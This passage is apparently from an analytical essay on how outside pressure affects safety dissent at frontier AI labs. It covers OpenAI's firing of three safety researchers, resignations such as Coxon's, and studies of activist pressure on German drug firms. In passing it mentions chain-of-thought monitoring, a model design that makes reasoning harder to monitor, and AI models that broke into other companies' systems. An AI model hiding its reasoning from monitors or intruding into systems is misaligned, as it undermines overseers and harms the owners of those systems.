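If Aschenbrenner's account is right, loyalty was also an issue. He said that the company's lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal and what he had done during the board crisis of November 2023. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and the Decoder article describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. The lawyer's questions would be the best evidence in this case of a siege mentality, but the only source for them is Aschenbrenner, and the enemy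 would have been a faction inside the company.

His opinion of OpenAI's security has become much more respectable since then, and the company reportedly moved many engineers to security work in August 2026. But employees were still losing their jobs that autumn over the rule about showing material to outside researchers.

### The firings of October 2026

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is useful for safety because a person or another program can read it for signs that the model is planning something harmful. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had started a paper with researchers from several companies, arguing that labs should preserve the ability to monitor this reasoning. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI.

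On September 1, 2026, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The model reportedly used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. The design was a technical secret valuable to competitors as well as a warning sign for safety researchers, so nobody could fully explain the danger to an outsider without revealing part of the secret.

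Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarizes a later Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find its source. In September its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, including in messages set to disappear.

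News of the dismissals broke on October 1. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company also referred to a pattern of misconduct.

A week later the researchers posted a letter they had addressed to the bodies overseeing safety at OpenAI (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Each also posted a separate account, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes at some length. The accounts give three different reasons.

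| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the company gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| **Balesni** | Safety evaluations, and commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | Talking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
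| **Wang** | Co-leader of a program on making the case that a model is safe | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting work, later asked the IT department to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He also said that the head of safety summoned him and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

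In the letter, the three said they had not leaked the story to The Information and did not know who had. They argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get several companies to limit designs that hide a model's reasoning. They had also heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them. They asked the company to carry out its promise to embed outside safety evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside groups.

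On October 7, the day before the researchers went public, OpenAI sent staff a memo from an unnamed research leader. The leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On October 9 the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

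### What remains disputed or undisclosed

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated the three before firing them. Korbak and Balesni do not deny extensive contact with outside safety organizations, and Wang does not deny opening an executive's email. The two sides disagree about whether the rules allowed these actions and whether OpenAI's stated reasons were the real ones.

OpenAI says its policies were clear. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented, with policies "being developed in real time". Both could be partly true, because a company can have a clear rule against sharing confidential information but no clear rule on what employees may tell an evaluator the company has invited in.

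The public has not seen the policies, the information that the three allegedly shared or the findings against each of them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That description is too vague to show whether a competitor could have used the information. We also don't know who made the final decision or whether the researchers had received earlier warnings.

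If the three did send model designs to an outsider in disappearing messages, this would be hard to describe as routine consultation. Still, many people who work on sensitive subjects set their messages to disappear as a precaution, though deleted messages can't be used to clear anyone either. What Greenblatt was allowed to know also matters. He has worked at Redwood Research, one of the two organizations that OpenAI let examine its internal records after the Hugging Face attack. Telling him something that OpenAI had already shown Redwood would be much less serious than telling him about an unreleased design.

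Wang's account should be the easiest to check because, if she is right, the IT department has her request to remove the access and the executive has her message reporting the mistake. OpenAI has not publicly contradicted these details. But it says she broke the rules more than once, so the email may be only part of its case.

Even if the three researchers did break rules, that would not settle why OpenAI fired them. Someone who talks to outside organizations every week under half-written policies will probably break one at some point, and investigators who examine enough messages will find a violation. The company may be right that all three broke rules, and the researchers may also be right that it would have overlooked the same conduct in somebody else.

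### A siege response or ordinary enforcement

The order of events counts against the simplest version of the siege explanation. According to Nolan, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week as the firings, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI found the hidden recording device on September 30. These events came too late to have started an investigation already under way earlier in September, although they could have made managers less forgiving when deciding the penalty.

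The investigation reportedly began with the Astra article, although the public outcry over the summer's break-ins came first. Even a company with no enemies would want to know who had revealed a valuable design. The design was worth protecting because labs are racing each other, and for the same reason OpenAI would fire an engineer who described it to a friend at Google, whatever that engineer thought about safety.

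OpenAI's public statements contain little sign that it thought Korbak, Wang and Balesni were helping an enemy. Jason Kwon openly described Musk as trying to damage OpenAI when he defended the company's subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025, but the statements about the three are about trust and policies. This is weak evidence of what the company thought, since lawyers would have advised it to say nothing else.

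Some of the facts fit a siege response. The outsider under suspicion was a safety researcher, not an employee of a competitor. According to the Free Press Journal's summary, the Journal describes the three as people who had campaigned inside the company to keep the workings of AI systems open to outside scrutiny, so suspicion fell on people already known for an inconvenient opinion. But an investigator looking for the source of an article about hidden reasoning would naturally start with people who knew and cared about the problem.

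The government had treated Anthropic much more harshly that year, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have fired anyone for talking to outside safety groups, and several of its employees publicly supported Jacob Coxon's warning. If attacks alone led to dismissals, Anthropic should have dismissed more people. However, it had no comparable leak about the design of a new model, so either the leak or the companies' cultures could explain the difference.

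OpenAI also fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica in ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". As in October, the company gave a reason unrelated to the internal criticism and the critic denied it, which makes the October firings look like part of a pattern.

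Some critics will be fired even if criticism has no effect on who gets fired. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for tools to slow AI development. Suppose the company fires 2 percent of its staff for misconduct every year, regardless of their opinions. About eight of the signers would then be fired within a year. Reporters would take more interest in those eight than in a salesperson fired for the same offense. A few striking cases therefore can't show that critics are more likely to be fired. To show that, we would need to compare the dismissal rates of critics and similar colleagues.

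Fear of bad publicity also gives OpenAI a motive for secrecy, separate from any sense of siege or wish to protect a technical advantage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, citing a report in Wired, describes the company as "more guarded" about publishing negative findings by its economic researchers, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this, and one of them, Tom Cunningham, went to METR. A competitor could not use employment data to build a better model, so the caution is explained by fear of bad publicity rather than fear of losing the race. The same fear would apply to a story about unreadable reasoning.

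OpenAI's records could settle much of this. If the security team asked everyone who knew about the Astra design to unlock their phones, it was probably looking for any leaker, but if it asked only safety staff, it was looking for a leaker among them. The company could compare the penalties in this case with those for similar breaches by engineers who had never objected to anything, including people who leaked flattering news. The date of each policy would show whether OpenAI changed the rules after the conduct. It would also help to know whether anyone involved in the decision had argued with the three about Astra.

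OpenAI could let an independent reviewer examine these records and publish the conclusions without the secrets. It hired an outside law firm to review Altman's 2023 dismissal, although it published only a summary. Until there is a similar review of this case, the most likely explanation is that a leak started the investigation and competition made the leak serious. Outside hostility may have made the punishment harsher, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

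### How a justified dismissal can silence people

The chilling effect on other employees does not depend on which explanation is right. American judges developed the idea of a chilling effect in free speech cases. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court reasoned that people who fear a mistaken judgment against them will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than the law requires. They hold back lawful speech because they can't be sure where the boundary is.

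Suppose that Korbak, Wang and Balesni did pass on model designs and deserved to lose their jobs. A colleague has only ever sent outside evaluators test results, which the rules allow. In the units of the earlier model, let the value of changing a decision (*B*) be 100, the loss from punishment (*L*) 30, and the chance that sending the results changes a decision (*p*) 0.05. The expected benefit is 5. While the colleague trusts the rules, the chance of punishment (*q*) is perhaps 0.01, so the expected loss is only 0.3 and the colleague sends the results.

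After the firings, the colleague knows that three careful people are gone, that at least one was apparently dismissed for talking to an evaluator, and that the company won't say what broke the rules. If the colleague now puts *q* at 0.20, the expected loss is 6 and the colleague doesn't share the results. OpenAI has punished nobody unfairly in this example, but it has lost a useful exchange that its own rules permit. It would bring *q* back down by announcing that it fired the three for sharing designs and that sharing test results is still allowed.

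Unclear rules can make some people more careful and lead others to take more risks. The legal scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in a 1986 analysis of uncertain legal standards that some people take more risks because they may escape punishment even if they go too far. A vague rule at a lab may therefore silence a careful researcher while a reckless leaker keeps talking.

People also readily keep quiet at work even without a recent dismissal to worry about. In 2003 Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees in various industries, 85 percent of whom recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. Many feared that others would see them as troublemakers. The sample was small, but it suggests that some staff at any lab will keep quiet with very little discouragement.

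OpenAI insists that its policies were clear, but that doesn't resolve this worry. A rule is clear in practice if a careful employee can predict how the company will apply it. Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that he had thought it normal to ask outside researchers for comments on a cleaned-up document, and Balesni said something similar about his own work two years later. Both men have an interest in describing their conduct as normal, but OpenAI had more than two years after the first dispute to explain the rule. Still, Aschenbrenner's dismissal was widely reported, so the three had reason to know that sharing material with outside researchers could put their jobs at risk.

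A company may have good reasons not to explain a particular dismissal, since doing so might expose private information about the employee, invite a lawsuit or reveal the secret it was trying to protect. But it can still publish the rule, with examples of what staff may and may not share. The fired researchers asked for this, and the memo's strong agreement with them will mean little unless OpenAI does it. The law offers limited help to researchers in their position. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Nolan quotes, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organizations, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

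The fired researchers' claim that their dismissals had made colleagues afraid is plausible but hard to verify. They had just lost their jobs and could no longer see inside the company. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The press repeated the warning, which may itself have frightened people. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit at around the same time, but he resigned publicly and so had not been silenced. Measuring a chilling effect would require counting how often staff consulted outside groups or objected in writing before and after October 1, and comparing safety teams with others.

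Frightened employees may not stay silent. In November, Reuters and The New York Times were still able to report what OpenAI staff had told their managers about security. If a company makes employees afraid to contact an evaluator openly, some will talk to journalists anonymously instead. The company then loses control of the information and can't ask the employee any questions.

### Whether the work with METR ended

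In their letter, the dismissed employees said they feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much more limited access. METR declined to comment on the firings.

The relationship continued, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements for evaluators from four organizations, including METR, to work inside the company. OpenAI may always have intended to do this, since Altman had promised on September 12 to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The letter may also have helped by making it embarrassing to back out.

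The fear of narrower access is harder to assess. Each organization works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. METR and Redwood had only six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, so a continuing arrangement could give METR much more access than it had before. But the letter also defended informal conversations in which a researcher asks an outside expert about a strange result before anyone knows whether it matters. That researcher can't tell from an agreement between OpenAI and METR whether it is safe to consult the expert.

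## Who leaves, and what departures do to later dissent

Most of the safety critics known to have left frontier labs resigned. The people who worry most about safety have the most reason to leave, and each resignation changes who is left to object next time.

### How exit thins out dissent

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers. Twenty are deeply worried about safety and would all sign an objection to a risky release. Of the other 80, one in ten would sign, so the objection gets 28 signatures. Over the next year, ten of the deeply worried researchers resign, and the company hires ten people who think like the other 80. The next objection gets 19 signatures. Replacing a tenth of the researchers has reduced support for an objection by about a third.

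The 19 also face a greater risk of punishment. If managers picked one signer at random to punish, each signer's risk would rise from 1 in 28 to 1 in 19. In the earlier model, *q* goes up, and *p* probably goes down, because 19 names would impress managers less than 28 would. Some of the 19 may then decide not to sign.

The loss can be far greater if people wait for one another, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in a 1978 paper on collective behavior. In a group of ten researchers, the first might be willing to sign an objection alone, the second only if one other person had signed, the third only if two had, and so on. All ten would end up signing. But if the first researcher resigns before signing, nobody else signs either, so one departure cuts the number of signatures from ten to zero. The person willing to sign alone was probably also the most likely to leave.

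A closed culture or a race between labs could start this process without any outside attack. Hostility adds to it only if it disproportionately drives out worried staff, and it may not. A recruiter who is tired of defending the company at parties might quit because of public anger, while a researcher who took the job to reduce the danger might feel more needed. If attacks mainly drive away people who care little about the mission, those who remain will be more committed on average, and in Packer's model committed members are the most likely to object when they see their group doing harm.

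Worried staff also move between labs. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started the company in 2021, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon made the same move in 2026, looking for a more cautious approach. Moves like these would leave OpenAI with fewer dissenters and Anthropic with more, even if both companies treated dissenters identically. Comparisons of dissent at the two labs therefore partly reflect who chose to work at each.

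### When leaving gives critics more influence

Hirschman's point that the possibility of exit strengthens voice applies only if managers believe the threat and would mind losing the person. Suppose delaying a release would cost a lab $50 million, and losing the group of researchers who want the delay would cost it $80 million. If managers think there is a 70 percent chance the group will quit, their expected loss from refusing is $56 million, so they should agree to the delay. At 50 percent, the expected loss is $40 million, and they should release on time.

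How much managers would mind losing someone depends partly on the person's job. A lab in a hurry would soon miss a researcher like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Managers who think of the safety team mainly as a source of delay might be relieved to see it go.

There is no well-documented case of safety staff at a frontier lab winning a delay by threatening to quit. But such bargaining would normally happen in private, and both sides would have reasons not to disclose it.

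Someone who has resigned can no longer threaten to leave, but a public resignation can still help the people who stay. Suppose the first of the ten researchers publishes her reasons as she leaves, and the second treats this as somebody having gone first. The second then signs, and so do the other eight. If the first researcher leaves silently, nobody signs. OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged departing staff from criticizing the company, so they could also have reduced dissent among people who had no plans to leave.

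### BP after the Deepwater Horizon spill

Research on BP gives some idea of how public condemnation affects people's attachment to their employer. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for 87 days. BP became one of the most hated companies in the United States. Jennifer Petriglieri's *Co-creating Relationship Repair* (2015) draws on her interviews with BP executives about their relationship with the company.

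The spill and its aftermath left BP executives still attached to the company but doubting that it was what they had thought it was. Taking an active part in putting things right tended to restore their attachment, while executives who had no such part tended to become detached from the company.

This suggests that managers have some control over whom they lose after a scandal. A lab might have kept its most worried researchers by asking them to help investigate the summer's break-ins. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that a lab would instead leave the matter to lawyers and a few executives, and it might have lost those researchers by doing so.

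Renewed attachment could still discourage dissent if it came from explaining away what had gone wrong. Petriglieri studied executives' attachment, not whether they became more willing to object. BP had also helped cause a disaster, so the study can't separate the effect of being condemned from the effect of having done harm. The same problem arises with labs whose models broke into other companies' systems.

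### What the leavers blamed

None of the best-known people who left gave outside hostility as their main reason. The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 mostly complained about priorities and leadership. Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, blamed commercial aims. The team worked on ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power, but Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute" for months. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leaders' ability to handle human-level AI responsibly. Sutskever made no public complaint and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

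OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its two leaders resigned, so the remaining staff lost two senior allies and an organized group with a recognized right to argue for safety.

In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argued that these resignations were alarming because OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to do safety research. People who cared about the danger, he wrote, would have left only if the company had clearly given up on supporting their work. This overstates the case, because Leike could continue similar research at Anthropic. Still, leaving a well-equipped lab is better evidence of serious disagreement than writing an angry memo, because the person who leaves gives up much more.

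Two AI researchers who resigned in February 2026 explained their departures differently. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door*, the letter mentioned the company only vaguely and gave no clear reason for leaving. Sharma did write of repeatedly seeing how hard it is to let values govern actions, which sounds like a complaint about working habits but could also refer to commercial pressure. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, was much more specific in a New York Times essay that week, objecting to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT, a complaint about commercial aims.

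Coxon blamed the race, but described it differently at each company. In posts quoted by CTech, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He thought such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would eventually have to cut corners.

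In the same interview, Coxon came closer than the others to describing a siege mentality. He said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on. Zarkesh described a similar distrust of competitors in November. Both were talking about rivals who might win, not about the Pentagon, protesters or lawsuits.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, also blamed competition. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He was about to join METR, so he remained involved with the labs' safety problems.

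David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, criticized the company's working habits, telling NPR that its "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). A complaint about culture can include the way managers respond to bad news.

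Outside hostility could have contributed without any of these people noticing. If a lawsuit had made executives less willing to listen, an employee might see only that they no longer listened, and blame the culture. But Leike's complaint about computing power and Coxon's about the race would make sense even at a lab that faced no outside hostility.

Interviews with other former employees suggest that many had given up on being heard. In October 2026 New York magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) summarized in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. The interviewees had known about the risks from the start, and some had joined because of them, but they had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Employees described leaders who listened earnestly, promised to change and then did nothing.

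In the earlier model, that is a very low *p* with no rise in *q*. Coxon noticed something similar among colleagues who stayed. Before he quit, he talked to many of them, and they broadly agreed that the industry's course was dangerous. He told TIME, in an interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, that "almost resignation" kept them at work. They thought the race would go on whatever they did, so they tried to make their own work as safe as possible. An employee who feels this way may never object, even at a company where no one would be punished for it.

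### Coxon's colleagues speak up

Coxon almost certainly announced his resignation on Tuesday, September 8, though news reports disagree. Nolan's article in Fortune gives Monday, September 7, but Huamani's Associated Press report gives Tuesday, The Philadelphia Inquirer gives "late Tuesday", and a later Fortune article gives September 8. A copy of the post in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) is stamped 12:04 a.m. on September 9, which was still Tuesday in San Francisco if the stamp uses either universal or US Eastern time.

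Evan Hubinger posted his agreement with Coxon 83 minutes later. That left Anthropic little time to review the wording, although it hasn't said whether anyone did. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks then wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

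Benton published his essay on September 11. He had meant to write about his departure eventually, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. This looks like a public version of the ten-researcher example, in which one person's exit makes it easier for others to speak. Hubinger had apparently held his views for years, so Coxon's post probably gave him an occasion to state them rather than changing his mind.

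Coxon had just left the AI industry, and public hostility toward it may have helped the post reach so many people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the post with earlier warnings that had attracted less attention and noted the growing public anger over data centers.

Anthropic had issued no corporate response by September 9, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Nobody has reported that the company disciplined Hubinger or Marks. Anthropic's coming share sale gave it a reason to want them quiet. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) quoted an investor who wanted to see the extinction risk in Anthropic's filing for the sale. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. So Anthropic tolerated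 two of its team leaders agreeing with its most famous critic when that could have cost it money.

This is good evidence that *q* was low for Hubinger and Marks, and weaker evidence about anyone else. Both are senior, and their warnings resembled those of Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who has publicly endorsed treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Hubinger defended the company's efforts, and neither he nor Marks asked it to cancel a particular release. Anthropic's response to a junior engineer who posted that a new model had skipped a specific safety test would be much better evidence of its tolerance for dissent.

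The wide attention to Coxon's post may also have protected colleagues who agreed with him, since firing one would have confirmed readers' worst suspicions. An employee who made the same argument in an internal meeting would not have had that protection.

Anthropic was slightly cooler toward Sharma in February. It thanked him for his research but told CNN that he had not been head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was presumably accurate, and it also made his departure seem less important.

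### No count of who leaves

No frontier lab publishes turnover figures for its safety staff, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable independent count. The closest is an estimate from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI and that about 16 were left. His estimate depends on whose work counts as safety.

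SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still at the company after two years, compared with 67 percent of OpenAI's. If both estimates are roughly right, OpenAI's safety staff left considerably faster than its staff overall. But they left after the board crisis of November 2023, which would explain their departures better than outside attacks would.

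Counting resignations in the news doesn't solve the problem, because reporters are more likely to cover a researcher who warns of catastrophe than one who quietly takes a teaching job. They also group departures that may have little connection, as CNN did when it covered Sharma's resignation alongside those of two co-founders of Musk's xAI.

To show that hostility reduces dissent, a lab would have to compare resignations before and after an attack and also record who replaced the people who left. A team that lost five worried people and hired five equally worried ones would have lost experience, but not necessarily its willingness to object.

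### Bengio's call to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a highly respected researcher whose work helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff to quit frontier AI companies. He addressed his appeal to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He wrote that he had once fallen into motivated reasoning himself, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

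Bengio rejected the argument that a careful company must win because its rivals are worse, since he thinks none of these companies is prepared to build advanced AI safely. As an alternative, he offered his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore had an interest in recruiting the people he was addressing, though he was open about it.

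Bengio conceded that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public. Unlike someone who left two years ago, they can also see an unsafe decision before it takes effect, and sometimes they are the only people who could report it.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader case against leaving in *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the view that worried people, companies and countries should "stop unilaterally" and raise awareness, whatever their competitors do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would most like a global pause in AI development but thinks it probably won't happen. Without a pause, Alexander argues, a good outcome depends on the leading companies being full of people who take the danger seriously, so persuading those people to quit makes a good outcome less likely.

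Mowshowitz agreed that a pause may well fail, and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought that quitting while raising the alarm plainly works, and that in moderation it would probably help even if the race continued. Coxon's resignation supports his view at least on public awareness, but it is much less clear whether the resignation made either company more careful.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objected to the idea that the careful companies should build a lead and use it for safety work at the end. He argued that in practice this is the same as the plan of people who just want their own side to win, since both groups believe they are the good ones and must get there first. Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he would prefer a pause among everyone, or failing that, among the more careful companies.

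The effect of departures on internal dissent depends largely on which jobs the leavers had. Losing a capabilities researcher slows the company somewhat, while losing a safety researcher makes it somewhat less able to notice problems. Even if the safety researchers stayed and only capabilities researchers left, the teams that build new models would lose the members most likely to object, and those teams are often the first to see what a model can do.

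Bengio's appeal could also make it harder for those who ignore it to get a hearing. Hornsey and others found that insiders who seemed weakly attached to their group lost much of their advantage as critics. If managers start to assume that anyone who cares about safety is about to quit, they may read a worried researcher's memo as a sign that the researcher is leaving and stop trying to answer it.

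## When outside pressure gives internal critics more influence

Outside attacks that drive some employees away from a lab may give the critics who stay more influence. Managers under attack want to defend themselves, but they may also find it riskier to ignore their own staff. Research on companies targeted by activists partly supports this idea, as do several disputes at Google and OpenAI.

### How an attack can help an insider

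Suppose a researcher writes a memo warning about an untested danger, and checking it would delay a release and cost $15 million. The manager thinks there is a 1 percent chance that ignoring the warning will lead to an accident costing the company $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, so the release goes ahead. Then an attorney general starts investigating the company. If there were an accident now, investigators would find the memo, and fines and lawsuits would bring the cost to $2 billion. The expected loss is now $20 million, so the manager should delay the release, even though the estimated chance of an accident is still 1 percent.

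This only works if someone wrote the warning down, which gives managers a reason to discourage people from writing warnings down.

Outsiders can also give an internal critic arguments and allies. A researcher who has complained about a practice for years may be able to cite a newspaper investigation, and colleagues with little interest in safety may support the complaint because they are embarrassed. The effect depends largely on whether colleagues think the outsiders have a point.

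Public anger can also make staff harder to replace. In the earlier example, a group threatened to quit unless managers agreed to a delay costing $50 million. Losing the group would cost $80 million, so a 50 percent chance of it leaving meant an expected loss of $40 million, which wasn't enough to persuade managers. If good recruits no longer want to work at the company and replacing the group would cost $110 million, the expected loss rises to $55 million and the group should get its delay.

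An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. The most sought-after researchers also get favorable vesting schedules and a good deal of freedom to post their opinions on X.

### German drug firms and the anti-biotech movement

In the early 1980s German drug companies were among the world's leaders in genetic engineering. Ten years later some of the largest had fallen behind, and a $37 million Hoechst plant in Frankfurt stood idle. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) examines whether a protest movement had changed decisions inside these companies.

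The researchers studied six firms that made up about 80 percent of the research-intensive part of the industry between 1980 and 1990. They collected 295 newspaper articles, nine hours of television footage, and documents from companies and activists, and interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists. They stopped at 1990 to separate the effect of protest from the effect of regulation, because a federal law on genetic engineering took effect the next year.

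The movement was hostile. Activists compared engineered bacteria to nuclear contamination and linked genetic research to Nazi eugenics. They filed objections to building permits, sued, and bought a few shares so they could confront managers at annual meetings. But they never got onto a board or organized a successful consumer boycott. Executives rejected their arguments in private as well as in public, and the companies' public relations departments led the counterattack.

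The protests nevertheless changed what some firms did. Executives who promoted biotechnology risked looking embattled to their peers, so they pushed less hard. Scientists were uncomfortable too. A former head of research recalled that some did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticize it.

People who disliked biotechnology for other reasons could now strengthen their arguments by citing the public's ethical objections. Chemists feared that biotechnology would make their expertise obsolete, and heads of chemical divisions were competing with it for money.

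Protest also made investments riskier. Boehringer Mannheim got approval for a new facility in Bavaria within a few months, while Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt. One executive's rule of thumb was that going 50 percent over budget on development cut a drug's total return by 10 percent, while launching a year late cut it by 30 percent. Such delays would have made biotechnology less attractive even to a manager who ignored the activists' arguments. In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany.

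The effect varied with the company's business.

| Firm | Exposure to activists | Business | Biotech products in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hoechst, Bayer** | High | Chemicals, drugs and more | Less successful |
| **BASF** | Medium | Mostly chemicals | Less successful |
| **Schering** | High | Specialized in drugs from about 1990 | Successful |
| **Boehringer Mannheim, Boehringer Ingelheim** | Low | Mostly drugs | Successful |

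Executives at the diversified firms could put the money into chemicals instead. Executives at the specialist firms thought a drug company had no future without biotechnology, so they compared each risky biotechnology project only with other biotechnology projects.

The effects of protest and diversification are hard to separate with only six firms, because the most diversified firms mostly faced the most protest. The one useful exception is Schering, which was based in Berlin, a center of activism. It held back from commercial biotechnology until new managers took over in 1989 and decided that it was really a drug company.

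The study is only partly encouraging for internal safety critics. Weber and colleagues found no scientists or executives who took up the activists' cause. The people who gained influence were rivals for money and status, and some of the contested work moved abroad. An AI lab under similar pressure could keep a worrying model for internal use instead of releasing it, which would hide the model from the public without making it safer.

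The same process could also hurt safety staff. Protest weakened whoever the public associated with the contested technology. If the public instead ridiculed warnings about extinction, the executives who took them seriously would look embattled.

OpenAI and Anthropic also resemble the specialist firms more than Hoechst. Their leaders have no separate line of business to move money into, and they regard more capable models as their whole future. Outside pressure should therefore have less effect on their main work than on an AI project at Google, which has many other businesses.

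### Companies that activists targeted repeatedly

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, asked more directly whether repeated attacks make companies more receptive. They randomly chose 300 large US companies that had been in the Fortune 500 at some point between 1993 and 2009, and counted the boycotts and the shareholder proposals on social issues that each one faced each year.

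They measured receptivity by what companies did with those proposals. A company could agree to carry out a proposal, let shareholders vote on it, or ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, for permission to exclude it. If *P* is the number of proposals the company agreed to, *N* the number it tried to exclude and *V* the total, its score for the year is

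(*P*² − *PN*)/*V*² if *P* > *N*,

(*PN* − *N*²)/*V*² if *N* > *P*,

and zero if the two are equal. Scores run from -1 to 1. A company that received five proposals, agreed to one, tried to exclude three and allowed a vote on the other would score (3 − 9)/25, or -0.24. If it agreed to three and tried to exclude one the next year, it would score 0.24.

Companies that activists had challenged more often were more likely to publish their first social responsibility report the following year, or to set up a board committee on the subject. McDonnell and colleagues regard both as defensive measures meant to protect the company's image. They matched 121 cases in which a company took one of these steps with similar companies that had not. The companies that took the step became more receptive relative to their matches, and the difference was still there four years later.

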